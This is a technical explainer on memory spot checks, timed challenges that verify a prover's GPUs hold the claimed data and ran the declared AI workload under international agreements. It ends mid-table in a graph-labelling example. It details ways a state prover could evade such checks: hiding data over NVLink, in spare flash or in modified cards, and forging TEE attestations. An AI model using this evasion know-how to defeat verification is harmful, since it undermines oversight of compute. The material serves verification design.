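# Memory spot checks for verifying that a claimed computation ran on the claimed hardware

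## What a memory spot check can show and what it assumes

A memory spot check is a timed test of what a computer currently holds in its memory. One party picks memory locations at random, asks for their contents, and compares the replies with values it has recorded or can work out. Correct and prompt replies are evidence that the data is in that machine. Researchers first proposed these checks for phones and small embedded devices, and more recently for data centres that train and run AI models, where one government might want evidence that another is keeping an agreement.

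An operator might claim that last night it served one particular language model, and nothing else, on 1,000 named GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The operator is the *prover*, which runs the hardware and makes claims about what it did. The *verifier* wants evidence for those claims but trusts neither the prover's chips nor its software. Logging in to check would be useless because the prover controls the software that would report back. The verifier has to rely on things that are harder to fake, such as how many bytes a chip can store and how long it takes to fetch them from elsewhere.

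A spot check reply that arrives this morning is evidence about this morning's memory. To verify a claim about last night, the verifier must have asked its questions then, or hold a record that the prover fixed then and cannot alter now.

### Where an AI server keeps its data

A GPU's registers and caches are on the chip, next to the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the chip and holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, while the model runs. The host computer has its own ordinary memory, called host DRAM, and solid-state disks, which are slower. A server can also read another server's memory over the network by remote direct memory access (RDMA), so a verifier has to count that memory as storage too.

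The figures in the table are rough. The bandwidths come from *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note that models an Nvidia H100 GPU in round numbers. The larger HBM size comes from *Secure AI*, a product description by the server maker Supermicro. Cankaya collected most of the response times in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The larger disk figure comes from samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, which describes tests at the engineering firm Amodo Design.

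| Where the data is | Typical size | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU registers and caches | tens of megabytes per GPU | from about a nanosecond to a few hundred |
| HBM | about 100 GB (H100) to 288 GB (Blackwell Ultra) per GPU | about 3,000 GB per second |
| Host DRAM | a terabyte or more per server | 70–200 nanoseconds per read |
| Another server's DRAM, by RDMA | whatever the cluster has | 1–2 microseconds per round trip |
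| Solid-state disk | about 1 TB in a small machine, 15 TB in a GB200 system | about 10 GB per second; 3–6 microseconds per read on a very fast drive |

Memory in a neighbouring server can respond faster than a disk in the same server, so a deadline long enough for the local disk is also long enough for the neighbour's memory. Cankaya suggests thinking in terms of response-time domains, which are sets of storage locations whose response times the verifier cannot tell apart at the point where it measures them. Timing can show which domain holds the data, but not where in that domain the data is.

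### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes, called a hash. For a good hash function, there is no known practical way to find two inputs with the same hash or to recover an unknown input from its hash. The prover can therefore commit to a record without revealing it. The operator in the example hashes last night's logs and memory snapshots and sends the verifier only the hashes, which serve as a *cryptographic commitment*. If the verifier later asks to see a piece and the operator has altered it, the hash won't match. If the data is easy to guess, the prover adds random bytes before hashing so that the verifier can't identify the data by hashing guesses and looking for a match. If the prover hashes each block separately and then hashes those hashes together, it can later reveal one block without revealing the rest.

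In the system Cankaya proposes, almost nothing but hashes leaves the prover's site. The prover keeps the plain data, and when the verifier picks a random sample, that sample goes into an isolated evaluation environment on the same site. The hashes are commitments that stop the prover from changing its log later, but they don't show that the log is accurate, because a false log can be hashed too.

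### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A successful spot check might seem to support any of these:

- (a) certain data is in memory;
- (b) no room is left for other data;
- (c) the answers come from this device and no other;
- (d) the declared computation ran here.

Suppose the verifier asks for the bytes at a few hundred random addresses within the model's weights and the prover returns the right ones. This supports the claim that the weights are in memory only under certain conditions. The prover must be unable to predict the addresses, since it could otherwise keep only those bytes, and the verifier needs a copy of the weights or a commitment to check the answers against. There must also be a deadline too short for the prover to fetch the bytes from slower storage, such as a disk, or recompute them from a smaller amount of data. Even then, the sample only shows that most of the data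 is there, because a prover that has dropped a handful of bytes will usually pass.

A verifier can conclude that nothing else fits only if it knows the memory's true capacity and the data it asks about is incompressible and fills all of that capacity at once. Cankaya likewise describes the test for absence of free memory as a test for presence in which the challenged data takes up the whole device. Model weights rarely meet this condition. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. On a GPU with 288 GB of HBM, that leaves 148 GB, enough for a second, undeclared model of the same size. An honest server would use much of that space for the working data of live conversations, but the verifier does not know those bytes in advance. Proofs of secure erasure, in which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory, avoid this problem by filling the memory with noise,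 but the model cannot run in the meantime. The data must fill the memory all at once because, as samdorey points out, a prover whose disks are wiped one after another can move its hidden data from disk to disk.

Neither conclusion applies to a particular GPU until the verifier has ruled out help from other devices. If another device can supply the answers, the GPU under test may be empty, and the verifier has learned only that this much memory is full somewhere among the machines that could have replied. The claim that no room is left on this device therefore depends on the claim that this device answered. To establish that, the verifier needs either a deadline too short for data to arrive from any other storage or physical control of the cables. In the Amodo tests, samdorey allows one millisecond for a challenge to go out and come back, which is short enough to stop a cheater from recomputing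 the data but long enough for some 500 RDMA round trips. With a deadline like that, the verifier has to control the cables. Cankaya expects a well-placed probe to distinguish local from remote memory, because remote access adds a microsecond or two, about ten times the timing noise on a tuned connection, but knows of no demonstration between servers.

Response speed also does little to identify which GPU answered. Two GPUs of the same model in the same rack will answer about equally fast, but the operator promised 1,000 *named* GPUs. Seals, serial numbers and inspection can help identify them. Small timing differences between individual chips may also help, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using these differences as an identity.

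The biggest gap in a memory spot check is that occupied memory alone does not prove that the declared computation ran. Even if the right weights are on the right GPU with no memory to spare, the GPU may have sat idle, or it may have run the declared model on requests that the operator never declared. Cankaya treats the second case, an approved model in forbidden use, as the hardest violation to catch, and the weights in memory are identical whether the use is allowed or forbidden. To verify the computation, the verifier also needs a committed record of inputs and outputs and some way of testing that record. The usual test is replay, which means running the computation again on other hardware to see whether it gives the same result.

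Replay, by contrast, can show that a model produces the claimed outputs from the given inputs, but the prover could have produced them on any machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* likewise notes that existing schemes for validating GPU work by recomputing parts of it test whether the result is correct but don't identify the physical chip that produced it. To show that a particular computation ran on a particular chip at a particular time, a verifier has to link the evidence from replay and the memory spot check with a record that fixes the device and the time.

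### Why not ask the chip?

Manufacturers already sell a more direct check called *confidential computing*, which runs a program inside a protected region of the hardware, a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of what software it loaded, which an outsider can trace to the manufacturer's keys. In NVIDIA's version, a remote service checks evidence from both the GPU and the host processor against known-good values before the customer releases any secrets. This check typically happens once, at start-up, and does not slow anything down afterwards.

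If on-chip attestation works, it is better evidence than any spot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that on-chip features offer the most transparency of the verification methods it surveys, because every other method infers from outside what a chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. A signed certificate could show which code ran on which data, which a memory check cannot do. The technology is also improving. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 left its HBM and its links to other GPUs unprotected and that its successor encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that now covers data on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

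The trouble with attestation is its security record. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records encrypted traffic on a server's memory bus. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. They used these repetitions to recover the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations, which let them sign any statement they liked. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running the workload without protection, which is the kind of fraud to worry about with the operator of 1,000 named GPUs.

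In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a circuit board from $159 in parts. The board blocks chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel machines, they used it to launch a doctored virtual machine and obtain a valid report that the machine was a trusted one.

Intel and AMD can fairly reply that they never promised protection against physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for the same reason. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop. A customer who trusts the people with physical access to the hardware and worries about hackers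 still gets a good deal of protection. Guards and cameras could also keep out the devices used in these attacks, and memory spot checks need guards and cameras anyway, so the physical attacks alone do not show which approach is better.

Other weaknesses can be exploited without tampering with the hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's system that lets a malicious hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines, forge valid attestation reports. In this setting the prover is the host, so it controls the hypervisor. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work on a different flaw, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The protocol checks what software a server runs but not where the server is, so an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven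 ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

A deeper objection arises between rival states, because a Chinese verifier would have to trust American chip designers and their suppliers, or an American verifier would have to trust Chinese ones. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hardware trojan by changing only the doping of a chip's silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also notes that nuclear arms controllers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Removing flaws from finished hardware is also expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

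Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source chiplet beneath the HBM that would monitor memory traffic and attest to the workload. This purpose-built part might do better than spot checks, but it would have to go into new accelerators. Spot checks are appealing because they might work on the accelerators already installed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verification of compute use without TEEs among its open research questions.

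Some people who work on the software approach are not sure it is worth the trouble. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that two powers that distrust each other could instead put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. This simpler plan is probably better where both sides would accept it, but it does not help with hardware that a state insists on keeping at home and running itself.

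### Who might cheat, and how boldly

For the hard case, Cankaya assumes the prover is a government acting with all its domestic companies. It can rewrite firmware, practice attacks on replicas, and try to evade a memory check in four ways: storing the data elsewhere, recomputing it on demand, having another machine do the computing, or disabling the checker. The verifier may also be hostile and want to steal model weights, which is one reason to give it hashes instead of data.

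The verifier measures time with its own equipment and chooses challenges that the prover cannot predict. Both sides accept continuous monitoring of who enters the building and what they touch, along with random inspections of the equipment. Without those physical safeguards, the prover could secretly add a cable or a memory module, and the figures used to set every deadline would be wrong.

The prover also has something to lose. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a *covert adversary*, one who cheats only if unlikely to be caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

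probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

If a prover would lose twenty times as much from being exposed as it stands to gain from cheating, any detection probability above 5 per cent is enough to deter it. Repeating the checks also makes detection more likely. If a prover cheats every night and each night's independent check has a 3 per cent chance of catching it, it has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 100 nights. The checks therefore don't have to catch every instance of cheating. This reasoning fails if the prover no longer minds being caught or needs to cheat for only one night.

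A spot check also assumes that the verifier can distinguish cheating from false alarms. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, objected that a cheat could stay within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier got used to dismissing anomalies. The comment was about AI agents that inspect records, but timed checks have the same weakness, since a busy network card can delay an honest reply. If each of 1,000 GPUs receives 1,000 challenges a night and one honest reply in a million fails, the verifier will see about one false alarm a night. Cankaya concedes the difficulty and wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for tracing each alarm to a fault or to malice. The deterrence argument depends on such a procedure, and none exists yet.

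Memory spot checks cannot detect some violations. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared results were produced as claimed, confirming that declared models and data meet the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and finding hidden ones. Memory checks can contribute to the first and third, but they cannot find undeclared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes monitoring network traffic instead, also leaves that task to other methods.

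### A family of protocols

"Memory spot check" is a label for a group of methods with different aims, not a single protocol. Cankaya's survey shows how much they vary in what the timing must distinguish and where the timer runs. Memory-printing, designed for phones, fills the free RAM so that any hidden program has to use slower flash storage. It works best when a SIM card sends the challenges, because timing over the network varies too much. SAGE tests whether data is on a GPU or off it, and runs its timer in an Intel enclave on the same host, so it still depends on a trusted chip. MULTIPASS distinguishes a processor's on-chip memory from everything outside it, using a trusted microcontroller on a dedicated link.

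The proposals for AI data centres are newer and less developed. samdorey describes a proof of secure erasure that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and reports speed measurements on server hardware. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches "memory exhaustion protocols", which keep a machine's memory so full and the machine so busy answering queries that it can do little else. Its author thinks the note probably contains major errors and has not yet tested the scheme on an H100.

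## Establishing what the device can do

A verifier has to know how much memory a machine has before it can fill that memory. To set a deadline, the verifier also has to know how quickly an honest machine can answer and how quickly a dishonest one could fetch or rebuild an answer it had not stored. These facts are the *capability figures*. They are awkward to collect because the prover owns the hardware, knows it best, and gains if some of the figures are wrong.

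### What each figure is for

The verifier needs to know the capacity of every place that can hold data. The obvious ones are HBM, host DRAM, disks and on-chip caches, but samdorey points out that network switches have memory too, and leaves open how to wipe it. Part of the total capacity is *residual memory*, which the fill cannot reach, for example because the operating system is running in it.

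Memory speed is measured by bandwidth, the number of bytes per second once data is flowing, and latency, the wait before the first byte arrives. A test that makes the prover read its whole memory depends on bandwidth, while a request for one random location depends mostly on latency. A verifier can't estimate one from the other, because each generation of GPUs has brought two to three times the memory bandwidth and no improvement in latency, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

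When the device generates its own fill by repeated hashing, as in the Amodo tests, its hashing speed determines how quickly a cheating device could recompute a value it had not stored. The speed of every link to other storage determines how quickly the device could fetch that value instead.

| Figure | Where the verifier uses it | If its figure is too low | If its figure is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
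| Capacity of each kind of storage | Size of the fill | The prover has hidden room | An honest prover cannot store the whole fill and fails |
| Residual memory | Space exempt from the fill | The fill overwrites running software and an honest machine crashes | The prover can hide data in the exempt space |
| Memory bandwidth | Time allowed for reading or writing all of memory | The prover has spare time to fetch data from elsewhere | An honest prover is late |
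| Read latency | Shortest fair deadline for one challenge | An honest prover is late | The prover has spare time to fetch or rebuild data |
| Fastest hashing speed | Work needed to rebuild a missing value | The prover rebuilds missing data in time | Filling takes longer than it needs to |
| Speed of links to other storage | Which other storage the deadline rules out | Data held elsewhere arrives in time | The verifier sets stricter deadlines or cuts more cables than it needs to |

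Some of these mistakes let a cheat through, and others fail an honest prover or only waste time. The verifier can safely overestimate hashing speed. On a server processor, samdorey measured 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond deadline, and chose a fill whose values take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild. A prover would need hardware 60 per cent faster than the test machine to rebuild a value in time. Doubling the 65,536 would add only about 13 per cent to the hashing during the fill, by samdorey's approximation, but would also need more working memory.

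A margin of 60 per cent looks thin against a government. The test processor has 32 cores, and a cheat that could split the rebuilding evenly among them would be many times faster than any single-core timing suggests. To prevent this, each hash in the fill has to depend on the one before. A state could also build chips specifically for the rebuilding, as bitcoin miners did for the hash function SHA-256. Amodo's choice of functions gives some protection against using one processor in a server to rebuild the other's data. It fills host memory using a function that runs fast on ordinary processors, and HBM using BLAKE3, which suits GPUs. The verifier still has to time both functions on both processors to confirm that this protection works.

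The verifier has no such margin for error when estimating capacity. If it overestimates, an honest machine fails because it can't store all the required data. An underestimate leaves the prover with that much unchecked memory. The estimate must therefore be accurate to within the amount of hidden data the verifier will tolerate.

### An H200 in numbers

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H200, the successor to the H100, lists 141 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. It also lists 900 GB per second for NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and 128 GB per second for PCIe 5, which connects a GPU to its host computer. Both link speeds count both directions. A prover fetching missing data can use only the inbound half, which is 450 GB per second for NVLink and 64 GB per second for PCIe 5. NVIDIA (2022) gives the same one-way PCIe 5 speed for the H100.

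| Source of the data | Speed into the GPU | Time to move 141 GB | Data moved in 29 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 4,800 GB per second | 29 milliseconds | 141 GB |
| Other GPUs, by NVLink | 450 GB per second | 0.3 seconds | 13 GB |
| Host DRAM, by PCIe 5 | 64 GB per second | 2.2 seconds | 1.9 GB |
| A fast disk | about 10 GB per second | 14 seconds | 0.3 GB |

Suppose the verifier asks for a single number that depends on every byte in HBM. An H200 needs at least 29 milliseconds to read them all. In that time NVLink could bring in 13 GB from a neighbouring GPU, so a cheat could store 9 per cent of the fill there and use the freed space for a model with 6 billion parameters. A verifier who had considered only the PCIe link would have expected the cheat to free about 2 GB. If the verifier doubles the deadline to allow for slow but honest machines, the cheat can store 26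 GB on the neighbouring GPU. The verifier can prevent this by disconnecting NVLink, or by treating all the GPUs it joins as one large memory and filling them together.

These bandwidths are almost no help in estimating how long a request for one 32-byte value takes, because even the disk's connection can carry that in a few nanoseconds. The time depends mainly on latency, the wait before the transfer starts. The datasheet lists neither latencies nor hashing speeds, so the verifier has to measure both.

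The newer GB200 combines NVIDIA's own processors with its GPUs, which makes the host's memory harder to treat as a separate, slower store. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* explains that the processor and the GPU can each address the other's memory directly, which they cannot do over PCIe. In the earlier Grace Hopper design, NVIDIA says the link between them carries 450 GB per second each way, seven times the PCIe figure, and the GPU can use all the processor's memory as its own. With a deadline of 29 milliseconds, data could be hidden in that memory as effectively as in a neighbouring H200.

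Most of the storage in a GB200 system is its 15 TB of disk, and samdorey estimates that filling an entire rack would take 500 TB of data. If the 15 TB belongs to one compute tray, a rack's 18 trays hold 270 TB of disk. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200* lists 17 TB of memory for the rack's 36 CPUs. The rack's 72 GPUs add at most 21 TB, even if each had the 288 GB of the later Blackwell Ultra. The total is about 310 TB, some 190 TB short of the estimate. The estimate may assume larger disks, which operators can choose for themselves. Either way, a verifier can't infer a rack's capacity from its model name and would have to count the drives.

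### Memory the fill cannot reach

samdorey's program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of memory on a 2 GB Raspberry Pi, leaving roughly 5 per cent untouched. The program needed a stripped-down operating system, and the machine crashed when the program wrote to memory that the system was using. For a server, samdorey expects a minimal version of Linux to keep the memory that can't be overwritten below 1 GiB, but this is a target, and the Amodo team still has to find out how much the GPU drivers will add.

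An exemption of 1 GiB per server is small next to terabytes, but it adds up across a data centre. A prover with 1,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 125 servers and can carry 134 GB of hidden data through a wipe, almost enough for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. The prover couldn't run the model at any useful speed while it was scattered across the servers, but it could put the pieces back together once the verifier had finished.

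The chips have small memories of their own. NVIDIA lists the H100 as having a 50 MB shared cache and 256 KB of faster memory in each of its 132 processing blocks, about 84 MB altogether. The H200 uses the same processor. The program that generates the fill also needs some working space, which it can't overwrite while using it.

Flash drives are a bigger worry. They contain spare cells, which software on the host cannot address directly, to replace worn ones and give the drive's controller room to rearrange data. A drive sold as 1 TB but built from 1 TiB of flash would have nearly 100 GB more than its stated capacity. At the same ratio, a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk would have about 1.5 TB of spare flash, more than a thousand times samdorey's target for unwipeable memory. That target depends on slimming down the operating system, which would not reduce the spare flash. A prover that had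 rewritten the controller's firmware might keep data in the spare cells while the visible part of the drive passed every challenge. Removing the disks before the test may be simpler, and samdorey asks what a data centre would look like if its storage were separate from its compute trays.

Manufacturers could help by publishing fuller inventories. For some products they issue a "certificate of volatility", which tells customers what parts keep data after the power goes off. NVIDIA (2025) publishes one for Jetson Thor, a small computer module, with separate entries for volatile memory, non-volatile memory and mass storage. A verifier would want a similar certificate for every board in an AI server, including the network cards.

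### What datasheets and benchmarks miss

Datasheets are free and usually right about what the customer can use, but they can leave out memory that is physically present. The H200's datasheet lists 141 GB. Smith (2023), in *NVIDIA at SC23*, reports that the board carries 144 GB, in six stacks of 24 GB, and that NVIDIA holds some back so that it can sell parts with small defects. The other 3 GB would hold a model with 1.5 billion parameters at two bytes each. Ordinary customers can't access that memory, but the datasheet doesn't show whether a government with its own firmware engineers could.

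Advertised speeds can be further off. The drive in samdorey's tests had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, which would fill its 1 TB in about four minutes. It kept up that speed for the first 12 GiB or so, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and filling the drive took an hour and 35 minutes. Drives like this use a small area as a fast cache, around 30 GB on most 1 TB models, and the advertised speed applies only there. A verifier who had set a deadline based on the advertised speed would have accused an honest prover of cheating.

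Measurement is better, but the verifier mostly needs an upper bound on what the hardware can do. A benchmark run on the prover's own machine gives only a lower bound, because the prover can always slow the machine down or hide some of its memory.

Commercial tests tend to be designed to catch the opposite lie, in which suppliers overstate their hardware. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to join io.net, a marketplace where people rent out GPUs. io.net's *Proof of Work* page describes a test that makes each device solve puzzles to show that it is as fast as the supplier says. This test suits a marketplace where suppliers earn more by exaggerating. But a prover trying to get around an AI agreement would rather have the verifier think its GPUs are slow and small, and a puzzle can't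 detect a fast chip that is deliberately run slowly.

The verifier should buy a *reference unit* of the same model, through a seller the prover doesn't control, and have its own engineers make it run as fast as they can. This gives realistic latencies and hashing speeds, though the prover's engineers may write faster code. Units of the same model also differ in speed. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports that one of two workstation GPUs of the same model was consistently 2.6 per cent faster at 16-bit matrix multiplication. That gap is small if the deadline has a generous margin, but a prover with thousands of cards can cheat with its fastest one. Some operators design their own chips and don't sell them, in which case the verifier can't buy a reference unit.

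The larger problem is that a reference unit only tells the verifier about unmodified hardware.

### Refitted cards and moved labels

Nvidia sold the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with 24 GB of memory. Workshops in China convert it into a 48 GB card for AI work. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes the process. A technician removes the GPU and its twelve 2 GB memory chips and solders them onto a new circuit board that has room for chips on both sides. Twelve more chips go on the back, and a leaked, modified version of the firmware lets the card use the extra memory. The board costs $142 and the added chips $24 each, so the conversion costs $430 for anyone who already has the card and the soldering skills.

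Cards with added memory are now rented and sold commercially. igor'sLAB reports that Chinese cloud providers rent out a 48 GB version of the closely related RTX 4090D for three US cents an hour, and TweakTown describes similar conversions of the RTX 4080 as a proper segment of the second-hand market. Firmware changes can also reduce a card's memory. Repairers disable faulty memory channels and resell the card, which is why some RTX 3090s have 20 GB instead of 24. A verifier who inferred memory size from the model name would leave 24 GB unchecked on the modified RTX 4090D and would fail an honest owner of a 20 GB RTX 3090.

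These are all graphics cards with separate memory chips on a circuit board. The HBM in an H200 is sealed in the same package as the processor, so the same trick would also need chip-packaging equipment. A repair shop couldn't do that, but a government might be able to. Host DRAM is much easier to alter because it often comes in modules that anyone can plug in.

Physical inspection can catch some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* shows that the second set of chips is visible once a converted card is opened. Because inspection takes time and may damage the hardware, the verifier would open a random sample. If 50 of the operator's 1,000 GPUs have extra memory, opening 60 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten do, the chance falls to 46 per cent, and inspectors would need to open about 260 to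 restore it to 95 per cent. A determined cheat would therefore modify a few cards heavily. Doubling the memory of ten H200s would add 1.4 TB of hidden memory, enough for ten models of 70 billion parameters.

Opening the case does not reveal changes inside a chip. Inspectors could scan the silicon, but Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches the published design as an unsolved research problem.

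Inspectors can also be looking at the wrong machines. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes allegations that the group kept thousands of empty dummy servers in South-East Asia for inspectors to count, and that security cameras caught workers using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them from the real ones. A memory check would have exposed the dummies immediately, because an empty server couldn't have responded. Stickers that can be moved this easily are also unreliable evidence of a working server's model, and therefore of how much memory it has.

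A registry of chips would be harder to fool if it recorded each chip's specifications at the factory, along with an identity built into the silicon. The verifier could then look up a chip's original specifications, but it would have to trust the factory and wouldn't learn about memory someone added later. Current political interest is mostly in where chips are. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, mentions proposed US legislation that would require location tracking in advanced chips. Tracking would help in finding a chip but wouldn't reveal how much memory someone had since attached to it.

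### Making measurements hard to alter

A prover can object to even a careful benchmark on a reference unit, because the verifier took the measurements and could have invented a latency that no honest prover can match. Alpay and Başaran partly address this objection. They link every average and published number to the underlying measurements through a chain of hashes that ends in a single commitment to the entire record. Anyone with a copy of the record can recompute the averages and check the chain on an ordinary computer, without the original GPU.

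Alpay and Başaran also check that the GPU calculated correctly. Many GPU benchmarks multiply two large matrices, A and B, to get a third, C. The checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes one such comparison at most half the time and passes eight at most once in 256. GPUs round their results, so the two sides never match exactly, and Alpay and Başaran accept differences up to three times the largest they saw in correct runs.

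The check is only safe if the prover can't predict x. When Alpay and Başaran fixed x in advance so that others could repeat the test, they corrupted a result by 50 per cent of its size and it still passed. Comparing machines didn't reveal the corruption either, because when four GPUs were corrupted in the same way, their results matched exactly. Alpay and Başaran then derived x from a hash of the result, which caught the corruption on all four.

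The matrix check shows that the multiplication is correct, but it doesn't measure how long the multiplication took, which a verifier needs to know to set deadlines. The host computer writes the time into the record and, as with any hashed log, the entry could have been false from the start. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that their guarantees assume nobody has physically subverted the host. They also found that a speed measured on one device doesn't apply to another. On the same matrix tests, one server card performed 404 trillion operations per second and a gaming card from the same generation performed 217 trillion. If the original device is gone, rerunning the work on a different one can reproduce the arithmetic but not the speed.

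Their data contains a discrepancy that the hashes can't detect. They report filling 144 GiB (155 GB) of memory on an H200 NVL, a version of the H200 for air-cooled servers, and reading it at 7,013 GB per second. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 141 GB and 4,800 GB per second for that card. They also describe two processor dies, but the H200 has one. The card may have been a mislabeled newer model, or the measurements may be wrong. A verifier would have to examine the physical card to find out which before using the figures.

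The method is still useful for the reference unit. If both sides watch the benchmark, agree on which card is being tested and time it with a clock they both trust, a tamper-evident record would stop either of them from revising the figures after a failed check. The record also lists random and sequential read speeds separately, whereas a datasheet combines them. On the card labelled H200 NVL, reads from random locations across the whole memory ran at 43 GB per second, less than a hundredth of the sequential rate. Spot checks use random locations, so a verifier who planned a large batch of challenges around the sequential rate would fail every honest machine.

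## Filling the memory so that nothing else fits

Once the verifier knows how much memory a device has, it can require the prover to overwrite all of it with a *fill*, data that the prover cannot compress or rebuild before the deadline.

The verifier can send random data, which the device can't compress or recompute, but sending enough to fill the memory takes time. It can instead send a *seed*, a few random bytes from which the device computes the whole fill. A seed is quick to send, but the device could recompute parts of the fill later instead of storing them, so the calculation has to be slow to repeat.

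### Sending random data

Proofs of secure erasure began with the first option. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed it as a way to clear malware from small wireless sensors. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the sensor's writable memory, and the sensor stores them and then sends them all back. If malware still occupies part of the memory, the sensor has no room for some of the bits and can only guess them, and a faster processor doesn't improve its guesses.

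Sending everything back doubles the traffic. Returning only a hash would avoid that, but it wouldn't prove that the sensor stored the data, because the sensor can hash the data as it arrives and keep none of it. Perito and Tsudik instead ask for a message authentication code (MAC), which is like a hash but also needs a key, and they use the last 128 or more bits of the stream as the key. The sensor can't start calculating the MAC until those bits arrive, so it must first store everything before them.

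On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, the transfer took 59 seconds and computing the MAC took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm. To save time, the sensor can compute the MAC over a random tenth of its memory. Perito and Tsudik say this gives a 99.94 per cent chance of catching a sensor that has dropped 1 per cent of its blocks. Their formula gives about 99.4 per cent, so such a sensor would escape detection about ten times as often as they state.

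They also avoid a second transfer by having the verifier send the sensor's new software in encrypted form, which looks like random data, and reveal the key after the sensor passes. The sensor then decrypts the data filling its memory into the program it is supposed to run. The same method could in principle load an approved AI model after a wipe.

The protocol assumes that the sensor gets no outside help while it answers, and Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming its radio to ensure this. It also assumes that nobody has modified the hardware. They remark that software checks cannot work against a prover who has modified it, so the verifier needs to establish the true memory capacity first.

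For AI servers, samdorey estimates that sending 500 TB to a full rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, and therefore prefers sending a seed. Most of that data would fill disks, though. The rack's HBM and host DRAM hold at most about 38 TB, which the same link could carry in 13 minutes. The verifier wouldn't need to store a copy, because it could generate the stream from a secret key and regenerate any block it wanted to check. But it would need a trusted, fast source of data at each of a large data centre's many racks.

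### Why a simple generated fill fails

Suppose location *n* holds H(seed, *n*), where H is a hash function. The prover can discard the entire fill, keep only the seed, and compute one hash whenever the verifier asks for the value at a location. At samdorey's measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second, this takes about 25 nanoseconds, which is faster than reading the value from host DRAM.

Perito and Tsudik had already criticised an earlier sensor protocol for this weakness, since a dishonest sensor could trade computation for memory.

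If each value is a hash of the one before it, the prover has to compute the whole chain to reach the last value. But it can then store only every thousandth value and rebuild any of the others with at most 999 hashes, in about 24 microseconds. This frees 99.9 per cent of its memory and still lets it answer well within a one-millisecond deadline. To prevent this, each value has to depend on several others, in a pattern that stops the prover from quickly rebuilding the rest from any small set of values.

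### Labelling a graph

The pattern is a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The device gives each node *n* a label:

L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ))

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it), and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. A node without parents gets the label H(*n*). The seed selects a new version of H for each session, so the prover can't prepare the labels in advance.

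A graph of six nodes, arranged in three rows of two, is small enough to label by hand. Each node in the second and third rows has both nodes in the row above as its parents. The device has two memory slots, which should hold the labels of nodes 5 and 6 at the end. In this example, a toy hash with a seed of 17 gives node *n* a label equal to the remainder when (17 + *n* + 3*a* + 7*b*)² is divided by 97, where *a* and *b* are the parents' labels.

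| Node | Parents | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 17 + 1 = 18 | 33 |
| 2 | none | 17 + 2 = 19 | 70 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 17 + 3 + 99 + 490 = 609 | 50 |
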